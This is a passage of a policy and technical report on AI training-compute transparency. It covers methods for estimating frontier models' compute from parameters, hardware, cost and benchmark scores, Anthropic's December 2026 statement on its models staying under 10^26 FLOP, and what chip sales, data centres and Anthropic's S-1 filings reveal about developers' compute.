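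The answer for AI therefore depends on how decisive the race is, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with well-established fields and the final stages of research, and low decisiveness with new fields where nobody knows what will work. In 2023 they warned against hype about language models and cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. The case for low decisiveness is weaker now that developers use their models to help build the next ones, since a small lead may grow.

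Both models treat capability as fixed, so disclosure changes what rivals believe but not what they can build. In practice, publishing technical details may also help a laggard catch up, which neither model captures. The models fit disclosure of a compute total better than disclosure of a training recipe, because a compute total reveals a developer's position but little about its method.

### The case against secrecy

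Secrecy can also lead rivals to imagine a threat that does not exist. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The programme was secret, so the United States could not check, and its air force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who describe this case, think that credible information could have prevented a dangerous race.

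That may be too optimistic. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew it was ahead. Good information can also start a race. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in public view in October 1957, and the United States responded by speeding up its own programme and launching a satellite four months later.

Still, the missile case applies to AI because outsiders cannot check most claims about unreleased models. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that in an uncertain situation, what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to its rival. A government that does not know how much compute a foreign programme has used may plan for the largest amount it thinks possible.

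Secrecy also makes it harder to agree to slow down, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This pact is hard to negotiate if the two sides cannot tell who is ahead or by how much. A related model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Secrecy makes it hard to tell when the laggard has caught up.

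Secrecy also limits outside checks. AI Frontiers argues that unreleased models are the first to develop dangerous abilities, but that the public, policymakers and independent auditors cannot see their dangers. Market pressure may not make up for this, because security is expensive and a company that spends less on it may reach powerful AI sooner.

Much of the disagreement is about who receives the information. The race models concern what competitors know about each other, so they give no reason to hide a compute figure from a regulator or auditor who can keep it confidential. AI Frontiers recommends more disclosure to government and better protection against rivals and spies. The main objection is that secrets can leak. Confidential disclosure also leaves independent researchers and the public as uninformed as before.

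### Similar pressures, different choices

Competition alone does not determine what companies publish. Managers evidently have some freedom to choose, because similar companies disclose different amounts. Writer and AI21 Labs both sell language models to businesses, yet Writer disclosed far more about compute in 2025, and AI21 disclosed less than it had the year before.

The European rule on training data provides another test, because it imposes the same duty on large and small developers. By March 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues had found five public summaries to assess, most of them from open-source developers. Four passed, including those of Hugging Face and Swiss AI, and the one for Microsoft's Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published a summary in the required form. If a small research team can produce a summary, a large company can too. But the comparison does not prove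 that the large developers simply chose to be less open, because they also have more to lose from lawsuits and from helping competitors.

Changes at the frontier are better evidence because the companies there have a lot to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves in late 2026 despite competition, and OpenAI acknowledged that its figures would help rivals.

A company may also prefer a rule that makes every developer publish, rather than be the only one that does. AI Frontiers notes that at least one leading developer has called for mandatory disclosure. Under such a rule, each company would still give information to its rivals, but it would receive theirs in return.

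## Counting large models and estimating their compute from outside

When a developer does not publish its training compute, outsiders can estimate it from the model's size, its test scores, its training cost or the chips used to train it. Epoch AI has used all four to compile a list of 33 publicly disclosed models, from 12 developers, that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Its estimates for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are the least certain. In December 2026 Anthropic said that most of the models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

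### Counting the arithmetic

The most direct method needs only the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens the model learned from, D. Training compute, C, is then approximately

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to predict what follows a token. Calculating how to change each parameter to improve that prediction takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.

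Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If a developer trains on the same text more than once, every pass counts toward the token total. For a mixture-of-experts model, N includes only the parameters that are active on each token, so using the total parameter count would give far too high an estimate.

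Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database, recommends this approach over a hardware-based one because it does not require guessing how efficiently the chips worked. But the approach cannot be used for models whose developers publish neither number.

### Chips, hours and money

Some developers say more about their hardware than about their data. An outsider can then estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the length of the run, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation, which is the share of that peak speed the chips reached. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* presents this as the main alternative to counting operations.

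OpenAI reported that the largest version of Image GPT, a 2020 model that generates images, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. OpenAI did not publish the numerical precision or the utilisation, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation. A V100 can perform 1.25 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the estimate is 2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3, or about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

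Those assumptions can greatly affect the estimate. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50% of their chips' peak speed, but IBM's measured rate for Granite 3.0 8B, 6.8 × 10^17 FLOP per H100-hour, is about 19% of the chip's 16-bit peak. An outsider who knew IBM's chip-hours and assumed the usual range would have overestimated its compute by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6. Numerical precision can matter even more. Epoch AI notes that the compute for MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on a single V100, could differ by a factor of four depending on details of the arithmetic that its developers did not report.

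If a developer discloses only the cost of a training run, an estimator first has to divide it by the price of a chip-hour. At $2 per H100-hour, a $30 million run would use 15 million chip-hours, or about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the true price was $4, the estimate would be half as large. Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large's training compute this way, using prices from the cloud provider Scaleway, and got 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

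Costs that companies mention in passing are usually vague. In 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars and did not count as a 10^26 FLOP model, though future models would be much bigger. The blogger Simon Willison quotes Mollick's note about this. Epoch AI derives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP from similar comments, and the top of that range is about nine times the bottom.

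### Reading compute off test scores

Companies that keep their data, hardware and costs private still let people test their released models. Epoch AI uses the results to estimate compute, in four steps:

1. It collects benchmark scores for models with known training compute and for the models it wants to estimate.
2. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) that relates score to compute. Scores start low for small models, rise as compute grows and level off near the maximum.
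3. It takes the score of a model with unknown compute and finds the amount of compute that matches it on the curve.
4. It repeats this for every available benchmark and takes the median of the results.

A simplified version of the curve is s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m))). Here s is the score as a fraction of the maximum, x is compute expressed as a power of ten, m is the value of x at which a model scores 50%, and k sets how steep the curve is. Solving for x gives

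x = m + (1/k) × ln(s / (1 − s))

In an invented benchmark with m = 25 and k = 2, a score of 73% corresponds to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP and a score of 75% to 3.5 × 10^25. The same two-point gap near the top of the scale corresponds to a much larger difference in compute, from 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP at 95% to 5.5 × 10^26 at 97%. Scores on a benchmark that the best models have almost solved are therefore a poor guide to those models' compute.

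A more basic problem is that the curve gives the compute the reference models needed to reach a score, so a developer with better methods seems to have used more compute than it did. Epoch AI reduced this error by fitting the curves only to models at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It expected the secretive developers' models to be more efficient than Llama 3.

Epoch AI tested the method's accuracy on models whose compute it already knew. It removed a model from the data, refitted the curves and compared the estimate with the true figure. In one case it removed the whole Llama 3 family at once.

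| Model removed | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B alone | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
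| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so an error of up to a factor of five in either direction would put the true figure anywhere from 7.6 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI calls such estimates "fairly speculative" but useful.

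Five of the seven estimates were too high, and the largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, whose developer is known for efficient training. Seven results are too few to prove a bias, but one would expect the method to overestimate compute for an unusually efficient model. The test also included no model above 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so it gives little indication of how well the method works near 10^26 FLOP.

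Epoch AI did not use test scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. These models use extra computation while they answer, so the relationship between training compute and scores may be different. For example, OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's capabilities index with almost the same pretraining loss. Based on a curve fitted to ordinary models, such a gain would imply much more training compute, so the estimate could be far too high.

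Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro was also unsuitable because it came out later than the other models that Epoch AI estimated in this way. Methods had improved in the meantime, so its true training compute was probably lower than its scores implied.

### The list of models above 10^25 FLOP

To find models that might have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI reviewed recent releases from companies known to have enough hardware, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It also searched benchmark leaderboards, including two that focus on Chinese models, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It then tried to estimate the training compute of any model that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to exceed the threshold.

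Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported compute is just below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It included OpenAI's Sora and two versions of Google's Veo in its count of models above the threshold because people preferred their output to Movie Gen's and both companies had plenty of chips. It found no image, audio, biology or game-playing model above the threshold.

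The result was a list of 33 models. Epoch AI rates 9 of the estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative.

| Developer | Models | High-precision | Low-precision | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Google | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Nine others | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

The other nine are Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection, Nvidia, the Chinese companies ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei, and Aramco, the Saudi oil company. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for more than half of the list and all ten speculative estimates, but none of the high-precision ones. Epoch AI gives no figure for eight models, all from OpenAI or Google, and judges only that they probably exceeded the threshold.

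These ratings allow for large errors. In the database's documentation, Epoch AI uses three similar grades and gives each a 90% interval: a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". Epoch AI cites its GPT-4 estimate there as speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the training run, but GPT-4 appears in the list as low-precision.

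The total of 33 is also uncertain. Epoch AI lists 22 more models that it thinks probably used less than 10^25 FLOP but may have reached it. The 33 include Inflection-2.5, whose developer said it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, or 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI assumed 10^25 instead because the model outperforms Inflection-2, which used that much. The 33 also include Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training.

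The list may also include some training runs more than once. Epoch AI did not intend to count releases built on the same large model separately, but it lists GPT-4o, o1 and o3 individually. Their pretraining losses are almost identical, which suggests that they share a base. The list also has separate entries for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which both have a loss of 0.279, according to 机器之心.

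The list's most important limit is that, like the transparency index, it covers only publicly disclosed models. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the whole database has this limit because it depends on what companies, laboratories and other organisations make public. The list therefore shows that at least a dozen developers had probably reached this scale, but it can't rule out others.

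Most of the list dates from mid-2025, so there are certainly more models above 10^25 FLOP by now. The largest figure on it is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, which Epoch AI identifies as the first model in its data above 10^26. A later Epoch AI summary lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is only slightly more than Grok-3, although Epoch AI estimates that compute at the frontier grows fivefold each year. Developers may have done larger runs that outsiders could not estimate, or they may have found better uses for their chips.

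### What Anthropic said in December 2026

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that McCandlish wrote in a post on 4 December that most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and that Kaplan made the same claim in an essay that day. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, McCandlish accepted that publishing would bring a competitive disadvantage but argued that the issue had become too important to keep secret.

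The 10^26 FLOP limit covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so it is stricter than a limit on pretraining alone. Epoch AI's figures are not exactly comparable because its database records later fine-tuning separately. The limit applies to the training of individual models, so it excludes the experiments that came before.

"Most" is a weak claim for a company that sells models in several sizes. 机器之心 lists four recent models in ascending order of size: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The statement could be true even if all the largest models took more than 10^26 FLOP, as long as most of the year's releases were small or medium-sized. At least some models below the limit advanced the frontier, but Anthropic did not identify them.

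Vladimir Nesov, the LessWrong commenter whose estimates for Claude appeared earlier, guesses in a thread started by backslashN that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below 10^26 FLOP and that Opus 5.0 may have been too. Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could be exceptions.

The statement also does not cover models from earlier years or from other companies. IT之家 reports that Anthropic cannot see its rivals' figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If it is right, outsiders should not reduce their estimates for OpenAI or Google as much as those for Anthropic.

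### Which estimates were too high

Epoch AI's list includes five Claude models, and Anthropic released all of them before 2026.

| Model | Year | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Test scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Test scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Cost |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Comparison with other models |
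| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models |

Anthropic's statement therefore does not show that any of these figures is wrong. Four of them are below 10^26 FLOP, and the only one above it, the estimate for Opus 4, is among the least certain. Epoch AI reasoned that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took about as much compute as GPT-4, that Sonnet 4 may have been a scaled-up version of it, and that Opus 4 was larger still. It also thought Opus 4 might be comparable to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Its explanation gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so a true figure below 10^26 would not be surprising.

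Anthropic's statement most clearly affected Nesov's estimate. Nesov had used the price of the Opus 4 series to infer that it has about 650 billion active parameters, assuming a profit margin and how efficiently the chips run. Nesov then assumed that Anthropic had trained on 120 tokens per active parameter, or 78 trillion in all, which gives 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP under the 6 × N × D formula.

After the statement, Nesov lowered the assumed efficiency of the chips, which reduced the model to about 450 billion active parameters. In a comment in the thread, Nesov also halved the tokens per parameter to 60, or 27 trillion tokens in total. The formula then gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. These two plausible changes reduced the estimate by a factor of four, and nothing in the public record had ruled out either version.

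The new figure is only a guess that Nesov adjusted to fit Anthropic's limit. If it is right, and if Opus 4 had the same base as its successors, Epoch AI's estimate for Opus 4 was about twice the true figure. That error is close to the average in Epoch AI's test of the benchmark method.

Some outside estimates may have been much further off. *My picture of the present in AI*, on LessWrong, estimates the compute used to train Mythos, the model that Anthropic released in preview form in April 2026. The estimate starts from the total power available to each leading AI company in late 2025, about 1 to 2 gigawatts, and assumes that 300 megawatts went to a single training run. That would power about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Over three months at 40% utilisation, using 8-bit numbers, the chips would perform 1.3 × 10^27 operations.

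That estimate is at least 13 times too high if Mythos is one of the models below 10^26 FLOP, but it may be right if Mythos is an exception. After the statement, Nesov considered 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic as a possible figure for Fable 5, the model that followed in June.

### Why outsiders tend to guess high

Estimates based on a company's hardware require an assumption about how much of it went to the final run, and that share can be small. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, it would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Anthropic could have spent many times that on experiments, reinforcement learning for other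 models and serving customers.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies using large amounts of compute to test which training methods work best. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that a developer wants to be sure of its methods before it pays for a long pretraining run. Grok 4 may show what happens when a developer scales up without the best methods. It was trained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Transformer notes that some people suspect xAI lacked the improved methods its rivals had.

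Better methods also distort compute estimates based on test scores. If developers learn to reach a given score with a third of the compute, a curve fitted to older models will overestimate a new model's compute by a factor of three. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress in capability to better algorithms, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. Updating the curve requires compute figures for recent models, which leading developers no longer publish.

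Kaplan expects the connection between compute and capability to weaken further. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP on any single run, if AI continues to make its researchers more productive. Kaplan still described compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because running experiments and producing synthetic data also require it.

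Estimates can also be too low. An outsider who does not know about a long reinforcement learning stage will underestimate a model's total compute, and two of the seven results in Epoch AI's own test were underestimates.

### Reactions to the statement

The statement worried people who hope to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. One commenter, backslashN, called it "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements of this kind. One such proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better training methods, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. If a frontier model needs less compute than the proposal's designers thought, smaller clusters that nobody monitors could soon be enough. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause in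 AI development could not last as long.

Nesov was less alarmed, because the answer depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the best methods discovered since cut that to a third, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. Matching Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, would take more. Nesov also expects Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is a quarter of Nesov's earlier forecast, but about three times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4.

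## What chips, data centres and accounts reveal

Outsiders who cannot see a training run can still look for the hardware and money behind it. A frontier developer needs hundreds of thousands of chips, data centres to house and power them, and billions of dollars, and much of this leaves a public record. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses that record to estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 20 to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The size of a single training run is much harder to estimate from this record, because developers divide their compute between serving users, experiments and final training runs.

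### What each trace measures

| Evidence | What it measures | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chips delivered, by manufacturer and sometimes by type | Every quarter, often before the chips are running |
| Satellite images | Buildings and cooling equipment | Days or weeks after the photograph |
| Permits and power connections | The most power a site can use | Often months or years before the site opens |
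| Cloud contracts | Money promised over several years | When the companies announce them, often before the capacity exists |
| Stock-market filings | Past spending and future commitments | One to four months after the period they cover, in Anthropic's case |
| Court testimony | Whatever the case requires | Unpredictable |
| Leaks | Spending, power and internal forecasts | Unpredictable, sometimes months before official figures |

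Chip makers report their sales every quarter. The sales database listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* combines these reports with company disclosures. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. That was double the previous quarter's total, and more than OpenAI was probably using for all purposes at the end of 2025. But sales figures rarely show who uses the chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies.

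Satellite photographs of a large data centre show how many buildings are finished and how much cooling equipment stands on or beside them. Almost all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, so the amount of cooling gives a rough upper limit on the power the chips can use. Permits for gas turbines or backup generators and grid connection agreements give similar limits. None of this evidence shows how heavily the chips are used, or by whom.

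Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana is fairly easy to link to a developer, since press reports widely describe it as built for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the campus held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. It is harder to tell who uses an Amazon site in Mississippi, which has the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s. At least one industry analyst believes that it also serves Anthropic, but it may have other users.

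### From gigawatts to H100-equivalents

OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have published its total capacity over several years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025.

To estimate the number of chips from power, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had sold, after allowing for a delay. It then works out how many chips of each type the extra power could run. OpenAI's gigawatts could refer to the computers alone or to whole sites, including cooling. Epoch AI gives the first reading a 90% chance. If the second is right, the power available to the computers is OpenAI's figure divided by 1.1 to 1.7.

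The estimate based on power is 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A separate estimate, based on press reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute that year, is 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 384,000 based on power and 506,000 based on spending.

For Anthropic, the starting point is a leaked OpenAI memo that put its rival's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Trainium2 chips provide about 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and Epoch AI uses 977 for the Nvidia and Google chips that make up the rest. It assumes that Trainium2 accounts for about half of the power, which makes the average about 865:

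1,377 megawatts × 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt ≈ 1.19 million H100-equivalents

The 1,377 megawatts is the middle of Epoch AI's range around the memo's figure. OpenAI wrote the memo for investors, and taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes the company using its lead as a selling point, so OpenAI had a motive to understate Anthropic's capacity. But other evidence suggests an even lower figure. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, only 42% as much as OpenAI, whereas the memo implies that it had about three-quarters as much power. This could be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

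Google and Meta own their chips, but outsiders can only guess how much of that computing power goes to frontier AI. Google had an estimated 3.42 million H100-equivalents in operation. Its parent company's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute served the cloud business, which rents chips to customers and also runs Google's Gemini models for them. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest. Together, these guesses give Google DeepMind 46% of the total, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents.

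| Developer | Compute in use, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI published these estimates in September 2026, more than eight months after the date they describe. It considers OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind uncertain because the two intervals overlap so much.

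### The delay between sale and use

Turning these totals into shares of the world's compute requires an estimate of how many chips were running. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but some of those chips were still in transit or in unfinished data centres. A chip maker may record a sale when it delivers to a server manufacturer, before any cloud company receives the hardware. Epoch AI cites the cloud company CoreWeave, which disclosed in May 2025 that installation took about three months and had cut that to weeks by the end of the year.

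Epoch AI therefore considered delays of one and two quarters. The table shows Epoch AI's later estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which add up to 3.55 million H100-equivalents, as a share of the world total for each delay.

| Delay between sale and use | Working compute worldwide (H100-equivalents) | Share of the three developers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million | 18% |
| One quarter | 16 million | 22% |
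| Two quarters | 12 million | 30% |

A longer delay makes the developers' share larger because it leaves fewer working chips elsewhere. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own services, which could raise the share by up to five percentage points. Even with Google DeepMind and Meta included, Epoch AI thought the five developers probably had less than half of the total. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, people running open models, and systems that choose advertisements and social media posts.

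The leading developers' share has probably grown since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI estimates that, over a longer period, Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Growth in spending is not directly comparable with growth in capacity, because a dollar usually buys more computing power each year, although a shortage in 2026 raised rental prices by about 30%.

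### Suppliers, witnesses and leaks

Suppliers sometimes disclose more about a developer than the developer does. *Anthropic's S-1*, an attempt by the investment site Augment to reconstruct the company's finances before Anthropic published them, notes that Anthropic's largest known contract came to light in a stock-market filing by a competitor, SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of the Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. An outsider who assumed that xAI was using every chip in Memphis would have been right in 2025, but a year later would have greatly overestimated xAI's computing power.

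Filings can also give clues about customers they do not name. Meta had signed a contract with CoreWeave worth about $2.3 billion a year once all the capacity was available. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's two largest customers accounted for 45% and 20% of its $2 billion revenue, and no other customer accounted for more than 10%. Epoch AI is almost certain that the two were Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, Meta was paying at most $200 million a quarter, or $800 million a year, which means CoreWeave was supplying at most about a third of what Meta had ordered.

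Court cases occasionally reveal figures that no filing contains. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Witnesses testify under oath, but they answer only what the lawyers ask, and Brockman's figure was for planned spending in a year that had not ended.

Later accounts show that one leak about Anthropic's compute spending was roughly right. In May 2026 Epoch AI relayed reports that this spending would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. Anthropic published its results five months later, in October. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion for the first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026) and $5.6 billion for the second quarter (Forlini, *Anthropic plans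 to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026), which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first.

### What Anthropic's prospectus contains

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement (Form S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but it can keep its drafts confidential at first. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a draft on 1 June, but gave no financial figures. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that the company did not have to make the filing and its drafts public until 15 days before it began presenting the offer to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on 26 October, almost five months after the draft.

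The first public version covered the period to the end of June. An amendment on 2 November added the third quarter, when Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on two costs, including $5.0 billion for compute rented under short-term commitments. Such compute costs significantly more than what Anthropic buys under multi-year contracts.

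This makes it difficult to convert spending into chips. Epoch AI's figure for that quarter's compute and infrastructure is nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year. At $2 per H100-hour, that would rent 2.3 million H100s around the clock, and at $3 it would rent 1.5 million. Both totals exceed the estimate for the end of 2025, so Anthropic's capacity very likely grew, but the accounts do not show by how much.

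The largest figure in the amendment is $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. They include about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud, up from $114.5 billion a week earlier. Forlini counted $542–567 billion of commitments in the first version, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put them at roughly $800 billion.

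Most of this money will pay for compute that Anthropic does not yet have. According to *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), a note by the investment firm AdValorem, Anthropic expects to incur nearly half of the total before the end of 2030. About $213.8 billion depends on conditions or comes from agreements that Anthropic or its suppliers may be able to end. The $69.8 billion due within twelve months of 30 September is the most useful figure for estimating near-term growth. It is about 1.7 times the annual rate of spending in the third quarter, although some of it may pay for capacity that will open later.

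### What securities law requires

American securities law exists to protect investors. A company selling shares must disclose its results, its main risks and anything else a reasonable investor would consider important, which clearly includes large obligations to suppliers. No rule specifically requires it to publish a model's size, training compute or the number of chips used to train it. The company would have to disclose an unreleased model only if investors needed to know about it or if omitting it made the company's other statements misleading.

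The law also allows some secrecy about contracts and customers. Companies normally have to file their most important contracts, but they can black out terms they treat as confidential if those terms are not important to investors. They have to report when a single customer provides 10% or more of revenue, but accounting rules do not require them to name it. Nvidia went slightly further in its annual report, stating that an "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting from Nvidia's cloud customers. Epoch AI recognised the phrase as OpenAI's description of itself.

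Filings are more reliable than leaks because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. But the SEC does not vouch for the figures. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, states on its cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The third-quarter accounts were also unaudited.

In the United States, a company that has never offered shares or bonds to the public usually does not have to publish accounts, so estimates of OpenAI's spending rely on journalists and witnesses. Large listed companies do publish accounts, but they can report an AI laboratory together with other activities. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $16.76 billion in 2025 on what it calls "Alphabet-level activities". Most of this was probably AI research, but the category also includes philanthropy and legal costs, and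 the total does not separate chips from salaries.

### Why total compute is not a training run

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users and about half for research and development, which includes final training runs as well as research compute.

As a rough calculation, 1.74 million H100s running at 40% of their peak speed for 90 days would perform about 5.4 × 10^27 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. If half went to R&D, that would be 2.7 × 10^27. If OpenAI spent about a tenth of its R&D compute on final runs, as it did in 2024, those runs would get 2.6 × 10^26 operations between them. An outsider who assumed that the whole fleet was training one model would overestimate that model's training compute by a factor of at least twenty.

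The figure of a tenth comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed their R&D compute spending in their listing documents. They had also published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could convert each final run's FLOP into chip-hours and then into dollars, the reverse of the method behind Epoch AI's estimate for Mistral Large.

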